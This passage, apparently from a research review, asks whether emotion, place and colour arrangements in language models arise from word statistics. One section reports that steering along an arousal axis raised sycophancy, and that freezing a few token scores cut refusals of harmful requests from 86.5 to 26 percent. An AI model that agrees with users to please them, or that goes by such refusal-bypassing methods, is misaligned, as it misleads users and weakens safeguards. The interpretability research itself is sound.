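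Removing the predicted part took out a third or less of the variance in the activations but eliminated most of the probe's success. For Llama, R² fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39 on coordinates, and from 0.78 to about 0.3 on year of death. Two controls show that the drop was not just a result of damaging the activations. Removing random directions with the same amount of variance had almost no effect, and the same was true of repeating the procedure with static vectors assigned to the wrong names.

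Any two representations that distinguish countries will overlap in this way, however they came to do so. Barenholtz therefore removed everything in the activations that could be predicted from the items' countries. The overall R² dropped to almost zero, as expected, but a new probe on the remainder scored 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude at ordering places within countries. The ordinary probe had scored only 0.35 and 0.23, presumably because fitting the large differences between countries made it less able to fit the small ones within them. Llama's activations therefore contain more local geography than the first comparison suggested.

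Most of that local geography is not in the word averages. When Barenholtz also removed what static vectors could predict beyond the country, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39, compared with 0.54 and 0.52 after removing random directions. Adding the static vectors to the activations raised R² by at most 0.01. Llama's activations contain nearly all the linearly readable location information in the static vectors, plus some within-country order that those vectors lack. The analysis used word averages rather than article vectors, so a better record of associations might also contain that order.

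Studies that report maps or timelines in embeddings still often omit a comparison with ordinary word averages. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) drew an axis from early to late texts and used it to put presidential speeches and news in order. They checked the axis against randomly chosen starting texts, which guards against chance. But the models they list all process context, so the results can't show whether word averages would have ordered the texts equally well.

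### Pain and emotions without a network

In their pain study, Tagliabue and colleagues compared sentences such as "The knife slices into my finger" with controls about fear, sadness and neutral events. The score was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pain sentence lies further along the pain vector than a randomly chosen control. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

On held-out sentences, averaged static word vectors scored 0.85 to 0.88, and the 25 language models scored 0.91 to 1.00, using the best layer of each. Static vectors can succeed where keyword counts fail, because a sentence can avoid obvious pain words and still use many words that often appear near them. An independent review was therefore wrong to infer that the models' success was not lexical from its finding that counting keywords reached at most 0.73. Static vectors also reproduced how the overlap between pain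 and fear depends on the baseline.

The language models' one clear advantage was in separating pain from intense positive experiences. They did this in every case, while the averages did so only weakly (0.66 to 0.71). Making this distinction seems to require more than the general vocabulary of a sentence.

For emotions, Barenholtz used the stories that Qwen2.5-7B wrote about twelve emotions under instructions not to name them. Vectors built from word averages separated each emotion from the other eleven at an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88 on new topics. They matched 41 to 51 percent of the stories to the right emotion, compared with about 8 percent by chance. Comparing the stories directly with the static vector for each emotion's name still identified 28 to 33 percent correctly.

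The result was much the same for human writing. Word averages scored 0.79 to 0.82 on the Reddit comments in GoEmotions, and 0.78 to 0.81 after Barenholtz removed every comment containing an emotion word or a synonym.

These scores show that a lexical explanation is still possible when a story avoids naming its emotion. Barenholtz did not run a language model on the same stories, so the scores don't show how much one would add. They also measure how well the vectors identify emotions, not how they arrange them. Vectors could identify joy and grief well without placing them at opposite ends of an axis.

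### Valence and arousal before the first layer

Hollowell tested the arrangement itself on Gemma 2. The test averages the model's input embeddings over each story's tokens, without running any of the network's layers, and then builds and cleans the 171 emotion vectors in the usual way.

In all six models, the first component of these input embeddings correlated with human valence ratings at 0.48 to 0.51. The second component's correlation with arousal was only 0.13 to 0.18, which was not statistically significant in any model. This difference between valence and arousal also appeared with two other sets of human ratings. About two-thirds of the way through the network, the correlations were 0.71 to 0.78 for valence and 0.36 to 0.67 for arousal. Rated valence therefore accounts for about a quarter of the variation along the first component in the input embeddings, and for 51 to 60 percent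 at the later point.

Much of the finer structure is also present at the start of the network. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* reports that in the largest base model, the cosine between "afraid" and "scared" was already 0.96 there, compared with 0.99 later. The full table of similarities agreed with the later one at 0.88, where 1 means identical. Agreement stayed near 0.89 for the first 22 layers, then rose to an average of 0.98 over the next five. The arrangement therefore changes most within a few layers around the middle of the network.

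The models' input embeddings also agree with one another. Hollowell fitted maps in both directions between every pair of the six models, thirty in all, and each map placed every left-out emotion nearest its own vector in the other model. The agreement is less surprising given that the models share a tokenizer and were given the same stories, so each calculation averages over the same tokens and only the vectors attached to those tokens differ.

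*Replicating the Geometry* concludes that the network has to construct arousal itself, but the evidence supports a weaker claim. The paper tested only the second component for arousal, and in the early layers of the same model arousal aligned better with the first or third, so it might also lie elsewhere in the input embeddings. In the raw vectors, the arousal correlation was between 0.19 and 0.33, and the cleanup lowered it in every model. With 45 emotions, a correlation of about 0.29 would pass a conventional significance test, so the highest raw value is not negligible.

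Older research suggests that static word embeddings contain arousal, but less prominently. In 2016, Geoff Hollis and Chris Westbury found that valence, but not arousal, was among the leading components of these embeddings. A year later, Hollis and other colleagues predicted human ratings of valence and arousal from such embeddings by fitting a direction to each. Gemma's layers may therefore make arousal a larger part of the differences between emotions rather than create it.

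Hollowell suggests that valence may be a property of words and arousal a property of situations, but does not test this. If so, a network would need context to recover arousal. That context is still text, so recovering arousal from it would not show that the network had learned about arousal from anything except how people write.

Input embeddings are also an imperfect substitute for word counts, because they may lack information that the layers can supply. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) clustered a transformer's static embeddings and found that they carry a wide range of meaning before the model uses any context. A low arousal score therefore shows where in Gemma the information is prominent, but not whether word associations could provide it.

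The correlations also don't show whether the later layers strengthen the early valence direction or build a different one that follows the same ratings. Both directions use the same coordinates in the residual stream, so a researcher could measure the angle between them. Hollowell proposes doing this, and also altering the early direction to see whether the later one changes, but has done neither.

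### Sentences that word averages cannot distinguish

A word average cannot capture every difference in meaning. For example, "Ann is calm but Ben is furious" and "Ben is calm but Ann is furious" contain the same words, so their averages are identical.

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote sixteen scenarios of this kind for Claude, each followed by a statement that referred back to both people. When the text mentioned the calm person again, activation of the "calm" vector was low in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while activation of the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. Claude had linked each emotion to the right person and retrieved it when that person was mentioned again.

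They also compared statements that someone was feeling a given emotion with statements that the person was not. At the emotion word, the vector for that emotion was active in the early layers in both versions. By the late layers, its activation was near zero in the negated version but still strongly positive in the other. Adding "not" to an average of word vectors shifts the average in roughly the same way whatever the emotion is. That shift cannot cancel joy in one sentence and grief in another, because the vectors for joy and grief point in different directions.

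Another test used two versions of a message about a couple's anniversary party. One version began by saying that things had been really hard, the other that they had been really good, and the rest of the wording was the same. On the shared words, the "happy" vector showed little difference between the versions in the early layers, but a clear one in the late layers. Static embeddings represent a word the same way in every context, so they would show no difference.

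The Tylenol messages, in which only the dose changes, are slightly weaker evidence. "1000" and "8000" have different static vectors, so the average of a message's word vectors would change a little. But the same numbers would change the average just as much in a sentence of the same length about walking, where a larger number is harmless. *From Stories to Features* (2026) therefore used a step count as a control. It repeated the dose test with Tylenol, cough syrup and ibuprofen in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 9B, and subtracted any change that also occurred with steps.

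The remaining response rose with the dose in all three models. However, the study showed only the two most responsive vectors from each model, next to a single random direction. Among many candidate vectors, some will respond strongly by chance, so a fairer comparison would use the two most responsive directions from an equally large random set.

Barenholtz accepts that averaged word vectors can't test such prompts and thinks the prompts are more likely to provide evidence about the model itself. The prompts show that the model combines the words of a passage to determine which emotion is relevant. But they provide little evidence about why the emotion vectors have the angles they do. Those angles could come entirely from word counts, even if the model uses whole sentences to determine which emotion applies. People also write about the danger of 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, so recognising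 it doesn't require knowledge from outside text.

*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) comes closer to testing the arrangement in context. The researchers gave 23 base models about a thousand words, each in a neutral sentence and in others that asked about, for example, the feelings the word evokes. They subtracted each word's activation in the neutral sentence from its activation in the others to measure how far, and in which direction, the context had moved it. A static embedding gives a word the same vector in every context, so this movement would always be zero.

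The movements followed a similar pattern across models. Hu and colleagues used the similarities between movements in one model to predict the movements of left-out words in another, with significantly better accuracy than chance. They also report that co-occurrence statistics cannot account for the models' agreement on where the words lie, and that this agreement collapses when the context is scrambled. Models therefore share structure that a table with one vector per word cannot contain. But they were all given the same prompts and probably trained on overlapping text, so they could have learned these effects of context from shared patterns in longer stretches of writing.

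### A fairer comparison

The existing comparisons change several things at once. GloVe and Llama-2 differ in how much text they learned from, which text it was, what they learned to predict, and whether they process context. They also differ in size, with 120 million stored numbers in GloVe's full table and about 7 billion in Llama-2-7B. The comparisons therefore can't show which of these differences explain a gap in their scores.

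More text does not always improve a static embedding. Word2vec was trained on roughly 17 times as many tokens as GloVe but did worse on years of death, perhaps because its training text was all news, while GloVe's included Wikipedia. A fair baseline would use the language model's own training text, which is possible with Apertus because its training data are public. Researchers could compute word vectors from the same documents, with as many dimensions as the model's activations, then use the same stories to build emotion vectors from both the word vectors and the activations.

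The next step would be to add context gradually. A transformer with one or two layers, trained on the same text, can use nearby words but can carry out only a few steps of processing. If its arousal axis were as clear as the full model's, local context would be enough to explain that axis. If arousal became prominent only in deeper networks, the explanation would have to include how they combine information over a passage. For places, article vectors could be another intermediate case, ideally with a separate procedure choosing the article instead of the experimenter supplying the right one.

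The stimuli would also need to have meanings that conflict with their vocabulary, as Barenholtz recommends. For emotions, these could be stories about a widow who is relieved at a funeral or a guest who is lonely at a wedding. Averages of the word vectors should place the widow near grief and the guest near joy. If a model's vectors from such stories still had the usual arrangement, their vocabulary could not be the reason. Researchers would need to compare all the distances between emotions. They would also need to look for arousal in combinations of components, not only in the second component, and test those combinations on emotions left out of the fit.

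Even then, a clearly better result from the deep network would show only that word averages are too simple. The network could still have learned the whole arrangement from the text it shares with the other models.

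## Does the agreement survive when the training text is not shared?

If language models arrange emotions similarly because they learned from the same text, models that share no training text should agree less. Such models are hard to find. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026), a study of structure common to separately trained models, notes that Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo all draw on Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), GitHub, books and Wikipedia. It counts models as independent if their design, training and data selection differ, because completely separate training text is unattainable at their scale.

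### Why twelve models are not twelve independent tests

Jeong's twelve models come from six families, with a base and a tuned version of each. Tuning barely changed the emotion pattern in the five families that agreed, so their tuned versions add little evidence. Two of those five families are generations of Llama, so the five come from four developers.

Models from different developers can be related too. Their web crawls overlap, and recent crawls include text written by other language models. Developers also deliberately generate training text with existing models. In distillation, a small model learns to match a larger model's predictions, as the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 did. Some models also share a token vocabulary, so they receive every stimulus story split into the same tokens.

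A standard formula shows how much such overlap costs. If the quirks of any two models correlate at r, an average over n models is only as reliable as an average over this many unrelated ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

If the quirks of twelve models have a correlation r of 0.5, the models count as 12/6.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise that number above 2. Nobody appears to have measured r for emotion arrangements.

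### Shared documents and shared statistics

Two models trained on separate random halves of a large collection of English text can learn nearly the same statistics, even though they share no documents. If "grief" and "funeral" appear together about 10,000 times in each half, chance typically makes the two counts differ by about 141, or 1.4 percent, which changes the PMI by 0.014. Real differences would be somewhat larger, because words cluster within documents. For a pair that appears about four times in each half, the typical difference is about 70 percent, so the statistics would match closely for common emotion words but not for rare words.

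Agreement between two such models would rule out memorised passages as its cause, but all three explanations would remain possible. Distinguishing between them takes a larger change. The table shows what each explanation predicts for several designs. One design retrains a model on the same text with a new random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. This gives an upper limit on the agreement expected from the other designs.

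| Design | If word statistics are the cause | If the world described is the cause | If the measurement is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text, new random seed | Close agreement | Close agreement | Close agreement |
| Separate documents in one language | Almost as close | Almost as close | Unchanged if the stimuli are the same |
| Different languages | Weaker where the languages use words differently | Close for things that speakers of both languages describe | Close if the stimuli are translations of each other |
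| Pictures and text | Weak, unless things appear together equally often in both | As close as the information common to both allows | Depends on how researchers match pictures with texts |
| Same facts, reworded text | The arrangement follows the new word counts | The arrangement stays the same | The arrangement stays the same |
| Altered or invented facts | The arrangement follows the new word counts | The arrangement follows the new facts | The arrangement stays the same |

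Agreement across languages cannot easily distinguish between the first two explanations. French and English writers both mention snow in January, so the counts for "janvier" and "January" will be similar for reasons outside either language. Rewording a text while keeping its facts would be a much better test, but most published work uses different languages or pictures.

### Adding a second language

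*Double Trouble* (2026) compared the effect of training text with the effect of the seed by training 40 models, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight other languages, including Chinese, Persian and German. After aligning the models' English token embeddings, it measured where English concepts fell along contrasts such as red versus white. In all 32 comparisons, bilingual models differed from English-only models more than English-only models with different seeds differed from one another.

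Dividing a model's capacity between two languages could shift its concepts whatever the second language is. But different second languages sometimes moved the same concept towards opposite ends of a contrast, so the content of the added text also affects how concepts are arranged. Such a shift can be larger than the variation between seeds and still be small compared with what the models have in common.

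### Models that learned one language each

The best evidence on unshared text comes from *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses Goldfish, a family of small models that each learned a single language from its own training text, with its own vocabulary. The nine main models have 125 million weights each and learned from about 1,000 megabytes of text.

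Zhou and colleagues gave each model the same sentences, translated into its own language, and compared the activations with CKA. Across the 36 pairs of languages, the average CKA score was 0.78 for matching sentences and 0.17 when they shuffled the sentences of one language. For these scores, they represented each sentence as a weighted average of its token activations, with more weight on later tokens. When they compared individual words with their translations, the average score was 0.38 for matching words and 0.03 for shuffled ones.

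The Goldfish models share a design, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on five larger models from different groups, one each for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. Matching sentences scored 0.71 on average, compared with 0.18 for shuffled ones. They describe these models as sharing nothing but the goal of modelling text, which slightly overstates their differences because all five are transformers.

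The models shared almost no training text. An audit found at most 0.1 percent English in the non-English collections for the nine main languages, or about one megabyte per model. But this kind of audit cannot detect translations. A French collection may contain French versions of the novels, scriptures and news reports in an English one.

Shared stimuli are a larger concern, because shuffling does not correct for them. If a sentence about a flood in 1998 is long, its French translation is also long, and it contains the same number and probably the same place names. These similarities cannot fully explain the score, because it rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, while the sentences stayed the same.

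Related languages agreed more closely. English and German scored 0.82, while Chinese and Arabic scored 0.64, and across all pairs the score fell as grammatical distance grew (correlation −0.64). The word-statistics explanation predicts this if similar grammars lead to similar counts. But English and German speakers also live near one another and write about many of the same things, which could explain their higher score too.

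The researchers also fitted a rotation from one model's activations to another's, using about four-fifths of roughly 5,000 translated sentences. On the remaining sentences, the rotated activation was closest to the correct translation 88.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent without rotation. A more flexible linear map did worse, at 81.4 percent. As with Hollowell's fitted maps, the success of a pure rotation means much of the arrangement already matched.

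The same rotation carried some factual content. Zhou and colleagues ran the English model on a sentence about one country's capital, rotated its activation at the country's name, and inserted the result into the German model while it processed a sentence about another country. This raised the German model's probability for the first country's capital in 85 percent of cases. Activations from the German model itself did so in 98 percent, and random activations in about 50 percent. Any increase counted as a success, so the 85 percent does not measure how often the German model would have named the inserted capital. The researchers also chose the starting layer that gave the best results for each language.

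*Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) found similar agreement in older language models. It compared three versions of BERT, one trained only on English, one only on French and one only on Chinese. Their embeddings had a partly shared internal structure, which the study also used to predict brain scans of people listening to the same story in those three languages.

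With invented languages, researchers control everything that two texts have in common. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) trained separate transformers on two artificial languages whose sentences could be translated into each other. The networks developed similar arrangements, and the similarity grew when the languages were more alike. The sentences describe no physical world, so a common hidden structure behind them is enough to produce agreement, whether that structure is a grammar or a sequence of real events.

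None of this work tested emotion vectors. A simple experiment would be to write stories about the same emotions in nine languages, with different plots in each, and compare how the emotion vectors are arranged in models trained on only one language. Models as small as Goldfish may not represent emotions clearly, but the larger single-language models could be used instead.

### Emotions in several languages

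Studies of emotion across languages have so far used the same model for every language. In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 26 emotion categories in English and Chinese with tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite an activation as a small number of active features, each meant to have a single meaning. For each emotion, they collected the features activated by up to ten associated words. In Gemma, this gave 8,249 features for English and 7,947 for Chinese.

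They then placed 9,215 English words and 6,780 Chinese words in three dimensions. Positions in this space correlated with human ratings of valence and arousal in both languages, but the method used the emotion labels to guide the placement. If it draws words for joy together and separates them from words for grief, some correlation with valence follows almost automatically. The significance levels add little evidence, because with 9,215 words even a correlation of 0.05 is highly significant.

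More importantly, the training text was shared completely. The same model processed English and Chinese, and a multilingual model can learn from translations and mixed-language pages that "joy" and its Chinese equivalent belong together. Wu and colleagues therefore show that one model can use similar features for emotions in two languages, but not that a model trained only on Chinese text would arrive at the English arrangement.

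*Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) has the same limitation. According to Xing and colleagues, it found a low-dimensional arrangement whose main axes resemble valence and arousal. Its test sets include English posts, French texts for children and German plays, but the same models processed all of them.

### Translating embeddings without matched texts

Most comparisons of two models use information about which item in one corresponds to which in the other. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared models without this information. They used text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector. For each pair of models, they collected vectors for two separate sets of a million passages, with no passage in both.

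The translator, vec2vec, is trained toward three main goals. A second network should be unable to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, translating a vector there and back should return the original, and translation should preserve the distances among vectors. The training includes no information about what any vector stands for, so the translator can succeed only if the two sets of vectors have matching overall shapes that are irregular enough to fit together in only one way. The vectors for a million passages evidently meet that condition, though four emotions in two close pairs are too regular to do so.

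On new passages, for pairs of models with different underlying designs, the translated vector was closest to the correct one among 8,192 candidates 82 to 100 percent of the time. Three of the models (GTE, E5 and Stella) look independent but are all based on BERT. The task was trivial for pairs of these models because their untranslated vectors already matched the correct passage at least 99 percent of the time.

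The two sets of passages did not overlap, but both came from the same collection of search questions and Wikipedia answers. The translator from GTR to E5 was right for 84 percent of passages like those it had learned from, but only 53 percent of tweets and 1 percent of hospital records. The embedding models had probably learned from overlapping web text too. The work therefore shows how much two arrangements can have in common without any matched items, but it doesn't test models with separate training text.

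### Pictures and stories

Pictures could in principle remove language from one side of the comparison. Xing and colleagues made the most thorough attempt at this for emotions in September 2026, using the vision-language models Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3. They extracted vectors for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise from seven sources. Three were sets of stories written by different language models, two were collections of photographed faces, and two were sets of generated images, one of portraits and one of scenes.

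Within a model, the vectors from stories and from pictures pointed in rather different directions, with cosines of 0.15 to 0.31. The relations among the emotions were more similar between stories and pictures. For three of the picture sources, a rotation fitted on five emotions predicted the sixth with an average cosine of 0.29 to 0.53, and all 27 comparisons beat shuffled labels by the margin set in advance. For RAF-DB, one of the face collections, only four of nine comparisons did. In the vectors from its photographs, disgust was nearer to happiness and fear was nearer to anger than in those from the other sources.

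The researchers gave all three models the same 3,000 photographs and found the rotations that best aligned their activations. A rotation fitted to photographs of ordinary objects and scenes from ImageNet, a standard image collection, raised the cosine between matching emotion vectors in Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL from near zero to 0.47. A rotation fitted to neutral faces raised it to 0.70. Neither fit used emotion vectors or labels.

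They then averaged the aligned vectors across all models and sources to get one consensus vector for each emotion. The differences among these consensus vectors span the shared emotion subspace, which has at most five dimensions. The original vectors had an average cosine of about 0.6 with their projections onto this subspace.

After alignment on neutral faces, the identity of the emotion explained 32.6 percent of the variance in the vectors. If the vectors from the 21 combinations of model and source were unrelated, it would explain about 1/21, or 5 percent, so the vectors have a substantial part in common. Another 66.8 percent came from differences between sources, their interactions with models and emotions, and noise. The model explained 0.4 percent and the modality (text or picture) 0.3 percent. Those low figures mean little because the researchers had already subtracted the average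 of the six emotions within each set, which removes nearly any difference that applies to all six.

The consensus vectors' first component correlated with rated valence at 0.93 and the second with arousal at 0.96. With six emotions, the 95 percent interval for the valence correlation runs from 0.48 to 0.99.

The researchers tested the consensus on two sizes of Gemma-3, neither of which had contributed to it. They used the same photographs to map the consensus vectors into each model, where these vectors corresponded with the model's own emotion vectors. The result therefore extends to another architecture, but it may still depend on shared text, because Gemma-3 was also trained on large web collections.

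Two of the three core models, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, may have started from the same text model, since both have 36 layers and a width of 4,096. Vision-language models usually begin as text models and then learn to take in images, so the activations for a photograph lie in a space that training on text had already shaped. The stimuli also depend on language, because people sorted the real faces into categories with emotion names, and the generated images came from prompts that named the emotion. The study is good evidence that models apply a similar arrangement to stories and pictures, but the arrangement could still have come from text.

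A cleaner test would compare a text-only model with a vision model trained on images without captions. *Displacement Geometry* compares vision and language models, whose training data overlap little, and reports that shared structure remains. But some vision models, such as CLIP, learn from images paired with captions, so only models trained on images alone share no training text with a language model. The paper leaves open how to separate the effect of shared data from that of shared structure in the world. No published study appears to have compared text-only and image-only models on emotions.

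### Colour as an outside standard

Researchers can compare a language model's representations of colours with CIELAB, a system that converts measurements of light into three coordinates: lightness, position between red and green, and position between blue and yellow. Distances in CIELAB approximate the colour differences that people see. Because the calculation uses no text, a match between CIELAB and a text-only model cannot come from shared documents.

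Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared the distances between colours with the distances between their names in several language models. They used the names that 51 English speakers had given to 330 colour samples, and took the average CIELAB position of each of the 18 most common names. When the names appeared in sentences, the best layer of BERT reached a rank correlation of 0.24 to 0.26 with the colour distances. Static fastText embeddings reached 0.23, and PMI vectors from neighbouring words reached at most 0.17.

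Abdou and colleagues concluded that large language models capture the colour arrangement markedly better than simple word statistics. But the advantage over fastText is small, especially since BERT's figure is the highest from many layers and fastText has only one. Their other test, which fitted a linear map from the word vectors to CIELAB, also gave close scores, 0.74 to 0.76 for BERT and 0.72 for fastText. The results support a limited version of both explanations: text reflects some of the world's colour structure, and simple statistics recover much of the colour structure in these models.

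Newer text-only models still do not match CIELAB closely. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) gave six models colour descriptions in several languages. With samples of 122 English descriptions, the CKA between the text-only models and CIELAB peaked at 0.20 to 0.26, mostly in the earliest layers, and fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 in the last layer. Agreement between languages within a model was higher, at 0.56 to 0.71 for the input embeddings and 0.29 to 0.56 for the last layer.

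Loyola and colleagues conclude that models learn how languages name colours rather than how colours look. If so, agreement between models would be poor evidence that they have learned what the world is like. But the two scores are hard to compare. The languages shared one set of weights, and related languages have similarly spelled words, such as "blue" and "bleu", which raises their agreement in the early layers. Six of the ten languages in one dataset also had fewer than 300 descriptions, and CKA tends to be higher in small samples.

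The match with CIELAB is low partly because the descriptions are imprecise. "Shark skin", for example, gives a model little information about the colour. In the four larger text-only models, the match was 0.31 to 0.40 for descriptions with a basic colour word such as "red", and 0.07 to 0.10 for those without one. Even "dark green" covers many visibly different shades, so no model could recover all the distances from such names. Researchers could estimate a fair upper limit by showing people the descriptions, asking them to pick the colours, and measuring how closely their choices match the originals.

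Emotions have no equivalent of CIELAB, since the usual ratings are themselves judgements of words.

### Subtracting text statistics from the agreement

When researchers cannot find models trained on separate text, they can try to remove the text's contribution statistically. A partial correlation can control for word statistics in general, just as it can for the vocabulary of the stories. The baseline is then a dissimilarity matrix computed from, for example, PMI vectors for the emotion words.

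In an invented example, two models agree at 0.85, and they correlate with the text matrix at 0.75 and 0.70. The partial correlation is

(0.85 − 0.75 × 0.70) / √((1 − 0.75²)(1 − 0.70²)) = 0.325 / 0.472 = 0.69

Most of the agreement seems to have nothing to do with text statistics if the text matrix is free of noise. But suppose the matrix's reliability is 0.7, meaning that two matrices built in the same way from separate samples of text would correlate at 0.7. Noise multiplies a correlation by the square root of the reliability, so the true correlations with the models would be 0.75/√0.7 = 0.90 and 0.70/√0.7 = 0.84. With these values, the partial correlation falls to 0.41. If the reliability were 0.62, the partial correlation would be about zero, and text statistics could account for all of the agreement.

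More text makes the matrix more reliable, but PMI vectors for single words still omit negation, word order and the development of a story. If both models learned from these features of text, the resulting agreement will remain after the baseline is subtracted, even though it comes entirely from text.

The subtraction can also remove too much, because text statistics may carry the structure of the world. Suppose that word statistics correlate at 0.9 with the pattern of people's feelings, and that each model correlates at 0.9 with the word statistics, with unrelated errors. The two models then correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and the partial correlation after removing the text is zero. Someone might conclude that the models reflect text and not feelings, although in this example the pattern came from the feelings. Removing the pattern of feelings instead would leave a partial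 correlation of 0.45, because the models also share the ways in which the text departs from that pattern.

Changing the training text avoids this problem. Karkada and colleagues erased the months' co-occurrences from a table of counts, but the equivalent for emotions would be to edit the text and retrain. Researchers could train one small model on a collection of stories and a second on a version that replaces stock phrases such as "joy and sorrow" and "pounding heart" but keeps every event. They could train a third on a version that keeps the phrases but changes the events, so that characters grow calm after an insult or laugh after a loss. If the first two models arranged emotions alike and the third did not, the events in the stories would explain the arrangement better than the wording would.

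## Do models use the arrangement?

A model may or may not use an arrangement of concept vectors, regardless of where the arrangement came from. A single vector can affect the output. For example, adding the "fear" vector makes a story more fearful. But this doesn't show that the distances and angles among the vectors affect what the model computes. Most experiments on emotions test only whether single vectors have an effect.

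### Steering Claude's preferences

Steering is a stronger test than probing of whether a model uses the arrangement. Researchers add a concept vector to the activations while the model runs and check whether the output changes.

Sofroniew and colleagues used steering to study Claude's preferences. They wrote a list of 64 activities and asked Claude to choose between the two activities in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs. They used the choices to calculate an Elo score for each activity, as chess federations do for players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

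They also measured how active each emotion vector was while Claude read about each activity. Activation of the "blissful" vector had a correlation of 0.71 with the activities' Elo scores, and activation of the "hostile" vector had a correlation of −0.74. These correlations don't show that the vectors influence the choice. A description of fraud might activate the "hostile" vector and separately lead Claude to reject the activity.

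The steering experiment separated the two possibilities. The researchers added an emotion vector while Claude read half of the activities, and left the wording and the other half alone. "Blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, the expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

If Claude chose an activity over an alternative half the time before steering, it would therefore choose that activity 77 percent of the time after "blissful" steering and 15 percent of the time after "hostile" steering.

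The more positively an emotion vector had correlated with preference, the more steering with it raised preference scores (r = 0.85 across 35 vectors). General disruption of the model would not raise some scores and lower others in the predicted order, so the vectors do influence the choices. However, the added vectors were half as long as a typical activation, which is a large change. They may also have changed how Claude interpreted an activity, so that a dull task seemed delightful.

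### Why similar vectors have similar effects

The 0.85 may look like evidence that Claude uses the whole arrangement, but a much simpler mechanism could produce it. Suppose the later layers respond to a single direction w, which separates good from bad. Steering with the vector for emotion c then changes the preference by

effect(c) = strength × (v(c) · w)

Each effect depends only on that emotion's own position along w. Two emotions with nearby vectors must have similar effects, because

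|effect(a) − effect(b)| ≤ strength × ‖w‖ × ‖v(a) − v(b)‖

The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" in Gemma 2 27B have a cosine of 0.987, so after scaling to length 1 they are 0.16 apart. Their effects on a simple later step can therefore differ by at most 16 percent of the largest effect any vector of length 1 could have. The arrangement limits what such a step can do with the emotions, even if no part of the model compares one emotion with another. Valence alone could account for all 35 effects.

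### Steering along valence and arousal

*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* steered along its fitted valence and arousal axes instead of towards single emotions. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering towards pleasantness raised the valence of the generated text by 0.75 on a five-point scale, as scored by a separate model, and steering the opposite way lowered it by 0.73. Steering along the arousal axis changed the text's intensity and left its valence nearly the same. But steering along the valence axis in either direction also made the text more intense. People likewise tend to rate very pleasant and very unpleasant words as more arousing than neutral ones.

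Steering along the same axes also changed behaviour that has no obvious connection with emotion. Lowering arousal made the model refuse requests more often, and raising it had the opposite effect. Higher arousal also increased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. On one set of political questions, the model matched the user's stated view 78 percent of the time without steering, 61 percent with lower arousal and 84 percent with higher. In the refusal tests, 29 to 71 percent of outputs at the strongest arousal settings were not normal text, so the largest effects are hard to interpret. Milder settings, where such failures were rare, produced smaller shifts in the same direction.

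The study attributes these effects to "lexical mediation." Refusals tend to begin with certain words and helpful answers with others. The two groups of words occupy different parts of the valence-arousal plane in the table the model uses to score possible next tokens. A push along the arousal axis therefore makes one group more likely and the other less likely, and the rest of the answer follows from how it began. If this is right, the model's refusals aren't caused by its becoming calmer in any richer sense.

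To test the explanation, the researchers froze the scores of 21 characteristic words at their values for the first position in the answer. Without steering, this reduced refusals of harmful requests from 86.5 to 26 percent, while freezing the scores of 21 random words had no effect.

The study also concludes that the steering effect collapses when the words are frozen, but its figures don't show this. With a mild push towards low arousal, the refusal rate was 90 percent normally and 44 percent with the words frozen. These were increases of 3.5 and 18 percentage points over the rates without steering. If the researchers recorded the frozen scores with steering already on, those scores would include its effect on the first word, which would fit lexical mediation. Otherwise, part of the effect must have come through something other than these words. The study does not claim that steering works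 only through them.

Random directions had almost no effect on refusal or sycophancy, even when the researchers drew them from the valence-arousal plane. This is puzzling because every direction in that plane is a mixture of the two axes, so most of them should have had some effect. The evidence that the model responds to the arousal axis is therefore stronger than the evidence that it uses the whole plane.

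### Moving a day around the circle

Calendar questions allow a more direct test, because the correct answer depends on how the days or months are ordered. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 29. Both did much better on the 144 month questions, with Mistral answering 125 correctly and Llama 143.

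The researchers fitted a circle to the leading principal components of the activations at the day's name. They then replaced the model's position on the circle with the ideal position for another day, calculated only from that day's angle. They set the rest of the activation at that word to its average over all the prompts, to remove any other information about the original day. If they replaced Monday's position with Friday's, the model should answer "two days from Monday" with Sunday instead of Wednesday.

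In early layers, changing only the two circle coordinates to Friday's values moved the model towards the new answer almost as much as copying in the entire activation from a real Friday prompt. Those two coordinates are evidently enough to specify the day. When the researchers tried positions inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answers suggested that the angle encodes the day.

This still doesn't show that the order of the days matters to the calculation. Seven well-separated points could serve as unordered labels, and a model that looked up the nearest label would respond to the intervention in the same way. To find out whether the order matters, researchers have to trace how the model gets from the day and the number to the answer.

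### Adding months in base ten

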